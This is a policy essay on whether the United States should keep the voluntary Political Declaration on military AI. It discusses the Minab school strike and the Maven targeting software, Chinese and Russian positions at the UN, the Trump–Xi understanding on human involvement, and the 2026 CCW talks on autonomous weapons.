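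The point about allies has a clearer mechanism. Writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2024, Depp wanted Washington to bring its most critical military allies into the Declaration to help build a consensus on safer use. Gallego's letter describes what the United States could lose if those allies stop trusting its weapons. It cites no case of a host government closing a base over an AI accident, so the loss is still hypothetical. But such a loss would weaken the American military, so an argument about winning wars has to account for it.

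### What the Minab strike can settle

Early in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab. The US military had reportedly labelled it a military site because of old data. According to a Guardian article described in Small Wars Journal (2026), the school had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest, people had failed to update a database, and Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, was fast enough to make the mistake lethal. Palantir, which makes Maven, sees no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by 26 November, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

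The Declaration's pledge to publish "appropriate information" about implementation could have helped with part of this. If the Pentagon had published how it defined Maven's uses, how it tested the software on out-of-date records and what it taught operators about such records, outsiders could judge whether stale data was a known weakness that the military had failed to guard against. They still wouldn't know whether the software or a person first proposed the school as a target, what the officer who approved the strike saw, or how long that officer spent looking.

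Human approval may not have been much protection either, since an officer who checks a target against the same outdated database will get the same wrong answer. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The target-selection records in the Senate's draft would get closer to an answer than anything in the Declaration, provided the final law covers targeting software like Maven as well as autonomous weapons.

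## Whether a voluntary text is worth keeping without China, Russia or a treaty

Better records of the Minab strike would help Americans judge their own armed forces but would not show them how China or Russia tests its targeting software. Neither country has endorsed the Declaration, so an American general could fairly ask why the United States should hold itself to standards its main rivals have not accepted.

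Most of the measures, though, protect the army that follows them. If the image-scanning software from the worked example raises five false alarms for every real target, the army that bought it will waste missiles and may kill the wrong people, whatever China does. The Declaration bans nothing, so it doesn't put a country at the disadvantage of giving up a useful weapon while a rival keeps it.

The absence of rivals matters more for accidents between armed forces. Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with autonomous drones. Each untested fleet has a 4% chance per year of firing on the other side by mistake, and good testing and safeguards cut this to 1%. These figures are invented, and the sum treats the two risks as independent. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is then:

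- Neither side tests: 1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 7.8%
- One side tests: 1 − (0.96 × 0.99) = 5.0%
- Both sides test: 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 2.0%

A navy that tests when its rival does not gets about half of the possible reduction, and the other half depends on the rival. Bringing in China and Russia would therefore have a real benefit, but the United States would still lose a good deal by dropping the measures because they stayed out.

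### What China and Russia want instead

China and Russia say they would rather discuss military AI at the United Nations. They showed what they meant at a meeting in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, which *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls the first such gathering under UN auspices.

China had voted for the resolution that created the meeting, and it supported setting up a new UN process. Vestner and Cleobury add in Just Security that China publicly favours a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but they expect it to be wary of anything that would soon constrain its military advantages. China abstained on the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, which fits that expectation. In Geneva its delegates also accused the United States, which had stayed away, of weak oversight of its AI companies.

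Russia had voted against the resolution but still attended, bringing a working paper. Its delegates said they could accept a dialogue that was inclusive, worked by consensus and involved all the big powers. They called REAIM, whose organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, "destructive" and said it let a narrow group of countries impose ready-made solutions on others. That complaint would apply at least as well to the Declaration, since the United States wrote the text before looking for supporters, although it then revised it.

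Russia proposed moving the subject to the UN Disarmament Commission, which every member state can attend. The commission makes recommendations by consensus, so Russia could block any result. Vestner and Cleobury suspect that the proposal was partly mischief. Earlier in the year the United States had opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the commission, which could then meet only informally. Klare reports that Russia's representative was also "adamantly opposed" to binding measures of any kind.

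If Washington waited for Russia's agreement, it would probably end up with a weaker text than the Declaration, or none. By starting with willing states, it had ten measures and 45 foreign endorsers within nine months. China's position is harder to predict. It might well join a UN process, but it has little reason to endorse an American text, and abandoning the Declaration would not make Chinese agreement more likely.

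### The Trump–Xi understanding

President Trump has meanwhile dealt with China directly. In September 2026 he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported on 21 November.

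The scope of this understanding is unclear. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying "any military decisions". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the understanding as covering major decisions and notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

The word "involved" is just as vague. If Trump and Xi meant that a person must approve every strike, the Pentagon would have to tighten Directive 3000.09, most obviously in the overdue rewrite. If they meant only that a person must be involved at some stage, such as launching the drone, almost every existing weapon already complies.

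Even on the strict reading, the understanding does not replace the Declaration, because the two overlap very little. The understanding is about whether a person takes part in a decision, while the Declaration, which lost its phrase on human judgment in November 2023, is mostly about whether that person has a well-tested tool and knows its limits. An officer who approves the scanning software's flags without knowing that 84% of them are wrong is "involved" in the decision but has not had the training that measure G calls for.

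The understanding includes China, which never endorsed the Declaration, but leaves out Russia and the fifty-odd states that did. The two could even complement each other. A new US–China channel on AI safety will need topics, and the Declaration's measures I and J, on testing and safeguards, would be a sensible place to start. The two governments could discuss how they stop malfunctioning weapons without giving any up. China might still refuse, if only because the list is American, but US officials could raise the same measures without mentioning the Declaration.

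### The case for a treaty instead

Disarmament groups, including Human Rights Watch and the international coalition Stop Killer Robots, want governments to go much further and adopt binding law on autonomous weapons. So does the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for it in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). These groups' recent statements concern the UN talks, not the Declaration. But anyone who shares their goal has reason to be unhappy with a voluntary text, because it may be too weak to restrain anybody and may use up effort that could have gone into a treaty.

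It is hard to deny that the Declaration is weak. It has no bans or inspections, and the best evidence against it is that the United States, which wrote it, shut down the diplomacy in 2025 without violating it, because it contains no binding rules.

There is much less evidence that the Declaration drew effort away from a treaty. The First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023 (Stop Killer Robots, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2023). The United States voted for it, and Vice President Harris announced the Declaration's first endorsing states the same day. Austria, which introduced the resolution, later led one of the Declaration's working groups. Seven countries proposed opening negotiations on binding rules in November 2026, and at least two of them, Austria and Belgium,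 had endorsed the Declaration.

The Declaration probably wasn't the main obstacle to a treaty. If it had been, suspending it should have freed some American effort to pursue one, but the United States became more hostile to binding rules. This evidence is limited because the new administration changed US policy on both the Declaration and binding rules at once.

The main obstacle is easier to find in Geneva. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, have discussed autonomous weapons there for years. In early September 2026 they were finishing a draft text. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post investigation, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Over about 15 hours, behind closed doors, American and Russian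 diplomats reportedly removed:

- requirements that systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- a clause obliging users to take ethical considerations into account
- a provision that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike

Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller ones struggled to keep up. Neither government responded to the Post's requests for comment. On 5 September, 128 countries agreed on a text that was not immediately made public, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

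The first deletion is the most awkward for the United States because Measures H and I of the Declaration come from the Pentagon's own "reliable" principle. American officials may still accept reliability as a policy but not want it in a text that could become law, where a court or an enemy's lawyers might use it against them. Or they may no longer care much about the standard. If the first explanation is right, a voluntary text is useful because it can record commitments that Washington would refuse in a treaty, but if the second is right, the American endorsement is worth little. The testing provisions in NSPM-11 somewhat support the first explanation, while the planned cut to the Pentagon's test office counts against it.

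Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the Post that the changes would mean "more civilian harm, less accountability". Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, said that the United States and Russia can block any significant progress the majority makes. That is true in a forum that works by consensus, so her side has a reason to want some standards in the meantime, even voluntary ones.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, without the major powers. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has never included the United States, Russia or China. Still, 154 states voted for the First Committee's resolution on it in 2025 and only one voted against, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make them harder to defend politically,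 but it would not bind the countries best able to build them. States can also leave a binding treaty, as Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to do with the mine ban in 2025.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would also not cover most of what the Declaration does. The June exchanges in Geneva dealt with targeting software such as Maven and with systems that recommend courses of action to commanders. Like the image-scanning software, these tools are not autonomous weapon systems. A clause on verifying targets could have covered some of them, but the American and Russian diplomats reportedly deleted it. Even with that clause, the treaty would probably have contained little about biased data, auditing or the training of intelligence analysts. A government that wants a treaty therefore doesn't need to give up the Declaration, and Austria has never treated the two as alternatives.

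### The sovereignty objection

The Trump administration fears too much international control, which is the opposite of the campaigners' complaint. When the First Committee voted on military AI in November 2025, the US delegation warned of "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Vestner and Cleobury report that the United States also said settling the future of AI at the UN would be a gross violation of national sovereignty, and they link its absence in June to the same argument.

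A year earlier, under President Biden, the United States had voted for a similar resolution. The table shows the First Committee's votes on the two subjects.

| Year | Subject | For–against–abstaining | How the US, China and Russia voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164–5–8 | US for, China abstained, Russia against |
| 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 161–3–13 | Unconfirmed |
| 2024 | Military AI | 165–2–6 | US for, China neither against nor abstaining, Russia against |
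| 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 156–5–8 | Unconfirmed |
| 2025 | Military AI | 163–5–5 | US against, China for, Russia against |
| 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 163 for, rest unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* lists the countries that opposed or abstained in 2023, and a United Nations press release does the same for military AI in 2024. The 2025 figures come from Reaching Critical Will, which counts 163 votes for the military AI resolution, while Klare counts 166. The other two tallies on autonomous weapons come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

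Support for both resolutions has stayed high, and Russia has opposed the military AI resolution both times. In 2023 the United States could present itself as more willing than China to discuss limits on autonomous weapons, but by 2025 it was voting with Russia and North Korea on military AI while China voted with the majority.

The resolution that the United States opposed in 2025 was modest. It convened three days of informal exchanges and, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), asked that office for a "written factual summary" of them. These steps could not control a technology, so the American worry must be about what might come next. That worry has some basis, because most states in Geneva wanted a new UN process, and the ideas discussed there included a binding ban on AI in targeting systems.

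The objection is much harder to apply to the Declaration. There is no central body to exercise control, and each government decides for itself what counts as "appropriate". The measures concern a state's own armed forces, not the AI industry. The United States also wrote them, largely by copying its existing policy, so it is difficult to see how they threaten anyone's sovereignty.

A more careful version of the objection is that voluntary standards can become binding over time. Other governments might cite the measures as evidence of what the law already requires, or copy them into a draft treaty. This could happen, although the Declaration explicitly leaves international obligations unchanged. But leaving would do little to prevent it, because the text is public and other states have already put similar practices into the A Coruña document. Leaving would also give the United States less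 say over how the standards develop.

The administration doesn't apply the objection consistently either. Trump's understanding with Xi is a promise to a foreign government about how the American military will use AI, and on the strict reading it would restrict commanders more than any of the ten measures does. The administration objects mostly to the forum. Vestner and Cleobury note that Washington has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a role for the UN.

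The United States' 2025 vote on nuclear weapons supports the same conclusion. The First Committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare writes that the resolution called on nuclear-armed states to make sure humans keep ultimate control over the use of these weapons. The United States voted against the resolution, although it had made that promise itself in 2022. The promise alone therefore can't explain the vote, and the United States may have objected to other parts of the text.

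### What Geneva decided in November 2026

The CCW's members met again in the week of 16 November to decide what to do with the September text. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. In a video message, he asked delegates for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

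A proposal by Austria, Belgium and five other countries to start negotiations failed. The UN talks ran over into Saturday 21 November, and the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak wording to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and says the wording leaves open whether any future rules will be binding.

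ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are reasonable, since the members have moved from discussing autonomous weapons to drafting a text on them, but any one of the 128 can still block it.

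The United States resisted binding rules in Geneva but did not block the result, though any member could have. So the administration can accept two more years of UN-backed work on a text about military technology, provided that nothing commits it to a binding one, even though its sovereignty argument would suggest otherwise. The Geneva text will cover only autonomous weapons and will need Russia's consent. Meanwhile, Washington is doing nothing with a broader voluntary text that more than fifty states have endorsed.
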